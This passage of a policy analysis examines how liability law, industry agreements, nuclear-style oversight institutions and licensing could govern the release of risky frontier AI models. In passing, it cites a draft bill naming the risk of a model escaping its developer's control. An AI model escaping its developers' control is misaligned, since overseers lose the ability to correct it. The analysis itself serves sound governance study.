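The 84% result comes from a book by Viscusi, Cass Sunstein and others. In his critical review, *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson (2003) found most of the experiments sound but thought their interpretation was slanted against juries. ExxonMobil had paid for part of the research. The book's main test of a verdict was whether it would produce an efficient level of safety, and Feigenson objected that punitive damages also exist to condemn wrongdoing. A juror who knows that a company saved money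 by accepting a predictable death may be condemning that choice rather than miscalculating. The criticism is fair, but a company deciding what to write down cares how jurors will react, whatever their reasons.

A frontier developer produces many documents of this kind, such as OpenAI's internal Safeguards Reports. If such a report estimated a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, a plaintiff's lawyer could show it to the jury next to the $3 billion the developer saved by not waiting. A developer that waited would still have a document showing it knowingly accepted a 0.1% chance. Numerical risk thresholds would increase this exposure, because they require a company to write down its risk estimate.

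Companies can respond to verdicts against them by writing less down. General Motors once gave employees a list of words to avoid in memos and reports, including "defect", "dangerous" and "safety". It later failed to disclose a faulty ignition switch, to which it eventually attributed 124 deaths. Nobody has shown that earlier verdicts caused this secrecy, but they gave the company a motive for it.

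Kierans and colleagues argue, on the contrary, that good records help a company in court. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thoroughly documenting how a company governs its risks could significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to obtain. A company can use such records to show that its managers looked for dangers and acted on them. Kierans and colleagues also think that voluntary standards, such as the US government's framework for managing AI risk, already help courts decide what reasonable care is, so a developer that can prove it followed them has a better defence.

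These two bodies of evidence partly concern different documents. A company's records should help its defence if they show that it found a danger and fixed it, but they can be ruinous if they show that it left the danger alone to save money. A frontier developer that reasonably accepts a small remaining risk is a harder case, because its records will contain both the precautions and the risk. The nuclear research surveyed professionals' opinions, whereas Viscusi's studies measured how ordinary people responded to an actual analysis, so his result seems the better guide to a jury trial, though real jurors hear both sides and deliberate. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi also found that the size of the award depended on how the company presented its analysis.

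Keeping no records is also risky, because a developer without them can't show that it took care. California and the European Union now require some documentation. A safe harbour, which would protect developers from some claims if they passed an outside audit, could reduce the legal risk of being candid.

### The law in December 2026

American courts have begun to accept product-liability claims against AI companies, but only for harm to one or a few people. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son formed an attachment to a chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed and treated the chatbot app as a product for the claims about its design. This opened a route to liability beyond the negligence claims that Weil had expected plaintiffs to rely on. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026,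 so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging negligence and defective design. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT. In a December 2025 suit, the estate of Suzanne Adams claims that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her. That case is closer to the hospital example because the victim was not the user. In all three cases the plaintiffs could point to conversations between one person and one chatbot, which makes causation much easier to argue than it would be after an anonymous cyberattack.

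Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives victims no new right to damages, and its fines of up to $1 million per violation are trivial compared with the $1.2 billion that a developer with $200 billion gains by releasing first.

European law is more favourable to injured people. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software and AI. A claimant doesn't have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The directive no longer lets member states cap a producer's total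 liability for deaths and injuries from identical products.

Only individuals can claim under these rules, so the patient's family could use them but the hospital could not. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, and in most circumstances a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for models whose abilities surprise their developers.

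A second proposed European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped claimants, businesses as well as individuals, by letting courts presume in some negligence cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, leaving those claims to the differing laws of the member states.

American legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish enough information about them. Both bills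 lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Under SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, a frontier developer that had published its safety reports would not be liable for causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly.

The Illinois bill would remove most of the expected liability in the release case, which would also remove the developer's legal reason to wait. The AI LEAD Act would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits but would not give developers more money to pay them.

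## Why solving one problem alone can worsen another

In the release case, neither liability nor an agreement between the developers reduces the expected harm on its own. The table shows the result of each combination, assuming that victims can collect up to $200 billion from each developer when liability applies.

| | No binding agreement | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **No liability** | Both release now: $20 billion in expected harm | Both release now: $20 billion in expected harm |
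| **Liability up to $200 billion each** | Both release now: $20 billion in expected harm | Both wait: $2 billion in expected harm |

Without liability, the developers earn more if both release than if both wait, so they have no shared financial reason to wait. Liability gives them such a reason, but each developer still does better individually by releasing. If they can also make a binding agreement, both wait and the expected harm falls by $18 billion.

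Each model still carries a 0.1% risk, and the people exposed to it have had no say. Of the remaining $2 billion in expected harm, the developers would expect to pay $0.4 billion, and the victims would bear the other $1.6 billion. Under negligence law the victims might bear the full $2 billion, especially since the agreement would make a six-month wait standard practice in the industry.

### How partial remedies go wrong

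Developers that agree on how long to wait are also choosing how much risk to impose on everyone else. Suppose another six months would cost each developer $0.5 billion and cut its model's risk from 0.1% to 0.01%. The extra wait would prevent $0.9 billion in expected harm per model, so it would be worth the cost. But it would save each developer only $0.18 billion in expected liability, so the two would agree to stop after the first six months. They would set the level of risk to suit themselves, as a cartel does with prices. The German car makers did something similar in their agreement on diesel emissions.

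A liability shield can undo an agreement to wait. If a law cut each developer's exposure in half, to $100 billion, each would count only a tenth of the harm. Each would then get $4 billion if they all released without waiting and $3.9 billion if they all waited. They would therefore agree to release, and the expected harm would return to $20 billion. A shield that covered only developers that had waited could avoid this, but someone would have to check what they had done with the six months. Under the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, developers would qualify for the shield by publishing safety reports that they write themselves.

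Government approval can also weaken a developer's incentive to act on risks it discovers later, if approval ends its liability. Suppose a regulator approves a model after the six-month wait, and the developer then discovers that the risk is really 1%. Withdrawing the model would cost the developer $1 billion. If the developer is still liable, leaving the model on sale would cost it $2 billion in expected damages, so it withdraws the model. If approval has ended its liability, it saves money by keeping quiet and leaving the model on sale.

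After a disaster, victims would turn to the government that had approved the model. American law generally protects federal agencies from lawsuits over policy judgments, so compensation would depend on what Congress chose to pay. Trout uses "charity hazard" for the distortion that arises when a company expects a government bailout to limit its losses. Officials, by contrast, would take the blame for a disaster but get no share of the earnings, so they might refuse models that the public would be better off having.

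Heavy liability can favour developers that the courts cannot reach. If an American developer must pay for all the harm it causes, it will delay its release no matter what its rival does. A foreign rival with no assets in the United States can release now and earn $7 billion, while the American company earns $2 billion. The expected harm is $11 billion, which is still lower than $20 billion. But the foreign developer has $5 billion more than the American one to spend on its next model, and after a few rounds it may be in the lead.

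The same thing can happen within one country. A start-up with $10 billion in reachable assets could pay for only 1% of a $1 trillion harm, so liability restrains it much less than it restrains a rich competitor. Governments can deny market access to developers that could not pay, but this does little to stop a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

The remedies also conflict over how much information to disclose. Outsiders and rivals need to see how a developer manages risk, but competition law and the fear of lawsuits discourage developers from telling them. If an external body published everything it received, outsiders could better judge the body's decisions, but developers might stop being candid with it.

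### Six questions for an external body

These failures suggest six questions to ask about any external body.

1. Who authorised it? A panel that a developer appoints has no more right to accept risk for others than the developer has.
2. What can it see? A body that knows only what the developer tells it cannot check whether the risk is really 0.1%.
3. What can it stop? Power over releases alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing.
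4. Whom does it bind? A developer outside the arrangement can take customers from those inside it, or cause the disaster they are trying to prevent.
5. What happens to liability after its approval? If approval ends liability, the developer has less reason to act on later discoveries. If approval has no legal effect, a developer may not bother to seek it unless the law requires it.
6. Who can overrule it? Outsiders need a way to challenge a decision that is too lax, and developers need a way to challenge one that is too strict.

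Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators, who could see a great deal but could not stop anything. The officials behind the June order to Anthropic could stop a model within hours, and there is no known way to appeal.

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American proposals on why to govern AI, what to govern, who should do it and how. Those questions help policymakers find the assumptions a whole proposal depends on. The six questions above are narrower because they concern a single institution, but they also cover who pays if its decision was wrong and who can reverse that decision.

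### Three linked institutions in American nuclear power

The United States handles all three problems in nuclear power through separate institutions that depend on one another. A public agency licenses reactors, a private institute arranges for operators to inspect each other's plants, and a federal law makes operators share the cost of a serious accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the public agency. The president nominates its commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Nobody can build or run a commercial reactor without its licence, and people who live near a planned plant can ask for a hearing. The NRC also decides how much risk is acceptable. Besides its limit on core damage, it expects operators to show that the chance of a large radioactive release is below one in a million per reactor each year, according to Behrens and Özcan. If all 94 operating reactors only just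 met that standard, the chance of a large release somewhere in the country would be roughly 1 in 10,000 each year. In the model-release case, a single model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster even after the wait.

Utilities founded the private institute, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the NRC's May 2026 *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. INPO has 22 members, including every company with a licence to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant. Their dues fund most of its budget of about $110 million. The NRC checks whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO compares it with a stricter standard of good practice.

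The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of nuclear power companies but requires them to have money ready for victims. Congress passed it because it wanted private companies to invest in nuclear power, and they were unwilling to risk enormous claims. If an accident is serious enough, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

| Question | NRC | INPO | Price-Anderson pool |
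|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Congress | The operators | Congress |
| What can it see? | Plants and their records | Plants, records and what staff say in confidence | Claims after an accident |
| What can it stop? | Construction and operation | Nothing directly, but it can suspend a member | Nothing |
| Whom does it bind? | Every operator | Every licensed operator, as a member | Every large operating reactor |
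| What happens to liability after approval? | The operator stays liable, up to the cap | No change | The cap is about $16.3 billion per accident |
| Who can overrule it? | Courts and Congress | Its board, mostly operators' chief executives | Congress |

Without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations would fail this test, because the companies it inspects also control it and it cannot close a plant. The Commission has that power and answers to elected politicians and the courts.

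### How information and money move between them

Plants send INPO operating data every month and report the most urgent events within six working days. INPO also evaluates each plant about every two years. A full review involves 18 to 25 specialists, who watch the operators handle simulated emergencies. Many of the people INPO uses work at other plants. Utilities lend it employees for 18 to 24 months at a time, and INPO expected them to lend about 650 more for short assignments in 2025. After an evaluation, INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5 and reports the results to the utility's chief executive.

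If a plant does not improve, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. INPO can ultimately suspend the company's membership. It also sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that NEIL provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities. INPO says its evaluations affect members' insurance rates.

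The NRC requires each site to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up the plant after an accident, and only NEIL sells it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. An operator that INPO suspended could therefore struggle to meet a condition of its licence. The blogger Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. But NEIL covers damage to the operator's own property, so the link between INPO and insurance gives operators a more direct reason to protect their plants than to protect their neighbours.

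The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) some of its operating data, which the NRC uses in its own oversight. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the utility to report the breach, and makes sure the NRC finds out if the utility does not.

After a nuclear accident, money for victims comes in layers. Each site has $500 million of private liability insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million in 2025. If claims exceed that $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool (94 in operation and one closed) must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. A court can trigger a further 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. Together, the layers provide about $16.3 billion.

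Victims might wait years for some of this money. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives a limit of $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. (The NRC's national report gives the yearly limit as $7.9 million, but that is the amount of the surcharge.)

The operator that caused the accident pays the same share into the pool as every other owner, about 1% of the total for each reactor it owns. By itself, this would be a weak incentive to take care. But it gives the other owners a reason to watch that operator, since a company with ten reactors could owe almost $1.7 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. INPO gives them a way to do so.

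Devanney argues that the industry created INPO because Three Mile Island made utilities realise that they were one another's insurers. That is plausible, but the accident never cost them anything through the pool, because insurers paid only about $71 million, including legal costs, of the $140 million available in the first layer. The utilities lost much more when the public turned against them. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill concluded that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

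### The safety record

American commercial reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every plant had just met the NRC's limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, the chance of no meltdown in that time would have been about 64%. At twice that risk, it would still have been about 41%.

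Smaller problems happen more often, so they are more informative. INPO reports that at the end of 2024 radiation doses and industrial accident rates were near their lowest ever, and that the median plant produced over 93% of the electricity it could. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. The industry aims to halve serious operating problems from their 2021 level, which INPO concedes is "proving to be challenging".

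These are INPO's own figures, but the NRC's inspections are consistent with them. The American Nuclear Society's *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* reports that in one round of annual assessments, the agency placed no reactor in the three worst of its five performance categories. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service briefing found that no accident since 1957 had caused public damage above the first layer of insurance.

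It is hard to know how much any one institution contributed to this success. Every American operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Devanney gives most of the credit to INPO, whose inspectors he considers far more competent than the NRC's. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought industry self-policing could supplement government oversight but not replace it.

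Offshore drilling supports the commission's view. The American Petroleum Institute wrote the oil industry's safety standards and also lobbied on the industry's behalf. For years it resisted a rule requiring every company to have a complete safety-management system, and the government adopted such a rule only after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby for nuclear power, partly because doing so could damage its credibility.

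Having the right kinds of institution is not enough either. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, officials and companies in Japan followed formal safety procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" about serious dangers.

### Subsidy, secrecy and cost

Critics describe the Price-Anderson cap as a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against losses above it. Japan's government has estimated the total cost of the Fukushima accident, including work on the damaged plant, at well over $100 billion, several times the American cap. Congress would have to approve any payments above the cap, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. In an accident as costly as Fukushima, most of the loss could fall on taxpayers or victims.

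In 1978 people living near planned plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap in the Supreme Court and lost. The Court accepted the guaranteed fund, together with Congress's promise to act if it ran out, as a fair substitute for ordinary lawsuits. Congress has since renewed the Act several times, most recently in 2024, extending it to 2065. The subsidy may be too generous, but elected representatives chose it in public and can change it. In the release case, a developer with $200 billion in assets also could not pay for most of the harm, but nobody has voted to accept that shortfall.

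INPO keeps its evaluations secret, so people who live near a plant cannot find out its score. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if their words stay within the industry. Its members are also supposed to keep INPO documents out of lawsuits, which gives staff one less reason to hold back but deprives victims of evidence. The public can still read the NRC's assessments, and the agency holds a meeting or other event for each plant to discuss them. Keeping INPO's evaluations secret and the NRC's public is a reasonable compromise as long as the NRC can discover serious problems without INPO's reports.

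Industry funding could compromise both overseers. The NRC must recover roughly $820 million of its $971.5 million budget for the 2026 financial year through fees. Licensees must pay these by law, so a utility cannot punish the agency by withholding money. INPO is more exposed because a board made up mostly of members' chief executives approves its dues every year.

The most serious criticism is that the system may have made existing plants safe while making new ones too hard to build. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice their original budget. Regulation was only one cause. Construction mistakes also contributed, and the industry as a whole faced competition from cheap natural gas. While new reactors were delayed, coal plants generated some of the electricity they could have supplied, and the resulting air pollution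 killed people, but the NRC is not blamed for those deaths as it would be for a meltdown.

### Conditions that AI lacks

INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC's power to close a plant and on the insurance a plant needs to operate. A frontier developer in the United States needs neither a licence nor liability insurance to train or release a model, so it could ignore an AI version of INPO and carry on as before.

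Nuclear utilities can also help one another with little harm to their own business. Many serve separate regions, and INPO says even those that now compete still share lessons about safety. Frontier AI developers, however, sell similar products to the same customers around the world. An OpenAI engineer who spent 18 months inspecting Anthropic's systems would learn a great deal that OpenAI could use, and competition authorities might object even if Anthropic did not.

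Utilities have a commercial reason to prevent many of the faults that INPO looks for, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops earning money. AI developers may not have the same incentive to prevent misuse, because a model can remain profitable even if it helps a criminal attack a hospital.

AI developers may not share a reputation as utilities do. Trout lists industry-wide damage from an "AI Three Mile Island" among the problems that no company has enough reason to prevent alone. The Hugging Face breach did not cause such damage. OpenAI launched Astra less than two months later and was soon seeking funding at a valuation far above the previous year's. If one developer's accident does not hurt the others, they have little reason to pay for inspections of its work.

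Reactors also change slowly enough for inspectors to learn from experience. An INPO team can compare a plant with dozens of similar ones and find much the same equipment when it returns two years later. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, each with new abilities and new ways to fail.

A reactor stays in the country that licensed it, but anyone can copy a model's weights across a border once they are public. A pool of a few frontier developers would also have to collect far more from each member than the nuclear pool, which divides a large loss among 95 reactors. Whether such a pool could work depends on how much the developers could pay and whether a law required them to join.

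The nuclear industry may soon face some of these difficulties. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place said that a fair number of new nuclear companies were in INPO's supplier programme but others were not. INPO has formed a committee to hear their concerns and consider how to adapt its methods. Unlike AI developers, these companies will need a licence before operating a reactor, which gives INPO time to recruit them.

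## Approval by a government regulator

A licensing law could treat frontier developers like nuclear operators. Under this approach, which lawyers call approval regulation, a company must convince a public agency that its product is safe enough before developing or selling it.

### How a licence would work

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes three American agencies that lawmakers could copy. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and, separately, its production. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a drug from early research through trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives separate permission to build and to operate a reactor, and requires features that limit accidents. For AI, similar requirements could include keeping a dangerous model off the internet and preventing anyone from copying its weights.

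In the release case, a licensing process might run as follows:

1. The developer meets the condition that triggers review and notifies the agency before training begins.
2. It submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable.
3. Agency staff and outside experts test the model and look for flaws in the argument.
4. The agency approves the model, refuses it, or attaches conditions, such as six months of work on safeguards.
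5. A developer that disagrees can appeal to a court. The law could give people at risk the same right.
6. After release, the developer reports incidents, and the agency can suspend or withdraw the licence.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose the developer says that releasing now carries a 0.1% risk, the agency suspects 1%, and neither can prove it. The developer must wait if it has to prove that the model is safe, but can release it if the agency has to prove that it is dangerous. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, would put the burden on the developer for the riskiest systems, because the possible harm is great and the industry has far more technical expertise than the regulator. The regulator would scrutinize the evidence and decide how much risk is acceptable.

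### Models, uses or companies

A law could apply to particular models, uses or companies. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of at least $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that such limits quickly become outdated. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's limit, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, partly because it used more computing power when answering. It is also unclear what counts as training, so a company could stay under the limit by not counting failed training runs or the computing power it used to generate training data. Lawmakers could instead require review of models with dangerous abilities, but then a developer could avoid review by not looking for them.

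Rules about how AI is used can apply very widely. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such rules also do little about dangers that arise in training, before anyone has bought the model.

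Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Spending changes more slowly than technology and is easier for officials to track. Financial regulators already oversee whole companies, since a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A company-wide rule can cover a stolen training method, an employee's sabotage, or two models that are dangerous only together, such as a highly autonomous one and a weaker one that knows how to make a pathogen.

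This is a good argument for supervising companies, but Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say that those companies should need licences. Their spending trigger would also not cover a developer that built a dangerous model for $900 million. A law could use spending to decide which companies the agency inspects, and capability tests to decide which of their models need approval. It would still need a second trigger to cover dangerous models that are cheap to build.

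### The economic case for supervised testing

Economists often recommend charging companies for the harm they do to others. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that this can fail even when a company could pay, because it may honestly expect less harm than the public does.

Their model has one developer, *N* households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or only to a test group, which may reveal how harmful the product is. In the second, it releases the product fully or withdraws it. Let *v* be a user's benefit after subtracting any harm to that user, and *e* the expected harm that each licence does to each person. The developer can charge *v* but suffers the harm as only one person, so the two release rules differ:

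- An unregulated developer releases if *v* ≥ *e*, using its own estimate of *e*.
- Society benefits if *v* ≥ (*N* + 1)*e*, using society's estimate.

If a licence is worth $100 and there are 999 households, society should accept at most 10 cents of harm per person from each licence, but the developer would accept up to $100.

Charging the developer for all the damage corrects this if both sides have the same estimate of *e*, but not if the developer is too optimistic. In the release case, suppose a developer with unlimited assets believes that both risks are a fifth of their true size. It expects waiting to save it $1.8 billion in damages, which is less than the $3 billion that waiting costs, so it releases now. A tax set in advance could correct for this optimism, but the regulator would have to know what the developer really believed. The developer would have a reason to exaggerate its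 worry, since that would lower the tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator can avoid the problem by limiting the number of test users, then approving full release or ordering withdrawal depending on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, and the method works even when the developer cannot pay for all the damage. The regulator should allow a larger test when the information from it is more valuable and a smaller one when each test user causes more harm.

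This policy is the best one given society's estimate of the risk, which the model assumes the regulator shares, but that estimate could be wrong. The model also leaves out rival developers and assumes that a release can be reversed, which is untrue of published weights. In the model, harm grows with the number of users, but a single test user could carry out an attack that causes a trillion dollars in damage. The result therefore supports staged release for harms that build up with use, such as fraud. For catastrophic risks, experts would have to test the system in a secure environment before it was tested on any customers.

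### What governments can do in December 2026

In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model, and restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

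But the Act does not require a developer to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Huijts adds that the Act generally excludes internal research models and testing before a product reaches the market, so it may not cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, is little help with a model that is not part of a regulated service.

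Federal testing of AI models in the United States is largely voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can test models by agreement and publish standards, but Mark and Scher note that it cannot enforce them. Anderljung and Korinek identified powers designed for other purposes that might stop a dangerous model, including the president's emergency authority, the Energy Department's controls on information about weapons of mass destruction, and the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) power over unfair business practices.

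The government has since improvised. It used export controls for the June order that led Anthropic to shut off two models, then lifted the controls on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* In September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can pursue a company that misleads its customers about safety, but it does not license models. State laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

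Most current proposals in Congress would let the government block a model but would not require approval for every model. One Senate draft combines a blocking power with a duty of care for AI companies and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The House's FRONTIER Act would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further and proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

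Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Registered evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

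The disaster in the release case is 1,000 times larger than the draft bill's financial threshold. But a developer could argue that a 1% chance of it is not an imminent risk, and the government would have to persuade a judge otherwise, so the bill might fail to stop even an immediate release.

Lau and colleagues report that a group of business leaders has urged Congress to let the government halt catastrophically risky models. The Trump administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

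### One rule for every developer

If the law prohibits release until a developer has completed six months of work on safeguards, both developers in the release case wait, without having to trust each other or make an agreement. The regulator can also require another six months of work, which the developers would have agreed to skip.

The penalty must exceed the developer's gain from releasing early. A developer that ignores harm to outsiders gains $3 billion, so the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be enough only if the developer's turnover exceeded $100 billion. An order to withdraw the model could cost the developer much more.

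A statute can also supply the authority a developer lacks, because elected representatives decide who may accept a risk for the public, and voters can replace those representatives. As the six questions show, much depends on what the statute covers.

| Question | A well-designed licensing law | The EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The national legislature | The European Parliament and member states |
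| What can it see? | Internal and released models | Mainly models on the European market |
| What can it stop? | Training, internal use and release | Sale or supply in Europe |
| Whom does it bind? | Developers that operate or sell in the country | Developers that supply the European market |
| What happens to liability after approval? | The statute decides | There is no approval, and liability continues |
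| Who can overrule it? | Courts and the legislature | The EU's courts and legislature |

Neither law gives people outside its territory a vote on the risk they bear.

### What approval does to later lawsuits

A regulator's approval can be a full defence in court, evidence of care, or irrelevant. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a medical device before sale blocked state-law claims that the device was unsafe. In ordinary negligence cases, following a safety regulation is usually evidence of care but is not conclusive. Under strict liability, which does not depend on care, approval normally makes no difference.

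A full defence against lawsuits removes a developer's financial reason to act on what it learns after approval, and a partial defence can too. Suppose a developer has $200 billion in reachable assets and its approved model carries a 0.1% risk. It then discovers a $60 million safeguard that would halve the risk and prevent $500 million in expected harm. If approval has no effect on lawsuits and victims always win, the safeguard saves the developer $100 million in expected damages, so buying it makes financial sense. If approval defeats half the claims, the saving falls to $50 million and the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

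A legislature could limit the defence to risks that the developer had disclosed to the regulator. That would discourage developers from hiding risks, but the regulator would still have to require safeguards like this one.

### Speech, delegation and due process

Mark and Scher conclude that American courts could uphold a licensing law if Congress drafts it carefully. The first issue is free speech, since courts have not settled whether software is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, since engineers write and discuss them with one another, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine.

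Even if the First Amendment applies, the government can require a licence if the law sets clear standards, ensures prompt decisions, provides access to a court and puts the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. A rule that does not depend on what a model says may not need these safeguards. But tests for bioweapon instructions probably depend on what the model says, so courts might require the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups peaceful conflict resolution, even though there was no proof that an attack was imminent.

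If courts treat releasing a model as speech, a law that makes the developer prove safety, as Anderljung and Korinek propose, could be unconstitutional. Congress might instead have to let the developer submit the evidence but make the agency justify any refusal.

The second issue is delegation. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can license frontier models. They also think it would be risky for a president to rely on the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies for national defence. A new statute would be safer in court and have a better claim to legitimacy than an executive order.

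Due process is the easiest issue to solve. Once a company has a licence, the government may have to give it a hearing before taking the licence away. In an emergency, the government can act before the hearing, as the Supreme Court allowed in a 1908 case about diseased food. Mark and Scher recommend licences that expire unless renewed, so that companies are not permanently entitled to them. They leave open whether the government would have to compensate a developer that could not release its model.

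### Objections to licensing

Slow rulemaking is a serious problem. For a major American rule, the White House can review the draft for up to 90 days, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can review the final version for another 90 days. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time officials spend writing the rule and answering comments. Asking developers for new information can require a separate clearance, which Mark and Scher say takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

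One proposal would have Congress exempt AI licensing from White House review and public comment. Ending public comment would take away one of the few chances outsiders have to influence the regulator. It would be better to let the agency update technical tests quickly but make it consult the public about how much risk is acceptable. Decisions on individual models could have a short deadline.

Regulators also lack expertise. Concentrating on a few large companies would help, as would making them pay for outside testers chosen by the agency. But even with more staff, regulators would know less about the models than the developers do. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Callander and Li suggesting that stronger competition between companies can make it harder for a regulator to get reliable information from them.

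A regulator could be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. It might then be too lenient with the leading companies or too strict with their competitors. Anthropic's draft shows why companies may be tempted to influence regulation, since it proposes the threshold for government action under a law that would regulate Anthropic. Anderljung and Korinek accept that regulation could concentrate the market, and propose subsidies for smaller developers and antitrust enforcement in response. A regulator that approved everything would leave outsiders little worse off than they are now, unless approval also protected developers from lawsuits or made the public less watchful. The risk of capture is therefore another reason not to make approval a full defence in court.

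A government could also use licences to reward allies and punish critics. Published criteria and review by a judge would make that harder, and a company that officials singled out without a rational reason could sue. The June order shows that the American government can already shut down a model at short notice without a licensing law, so such a law could limit political power as well as add to it.

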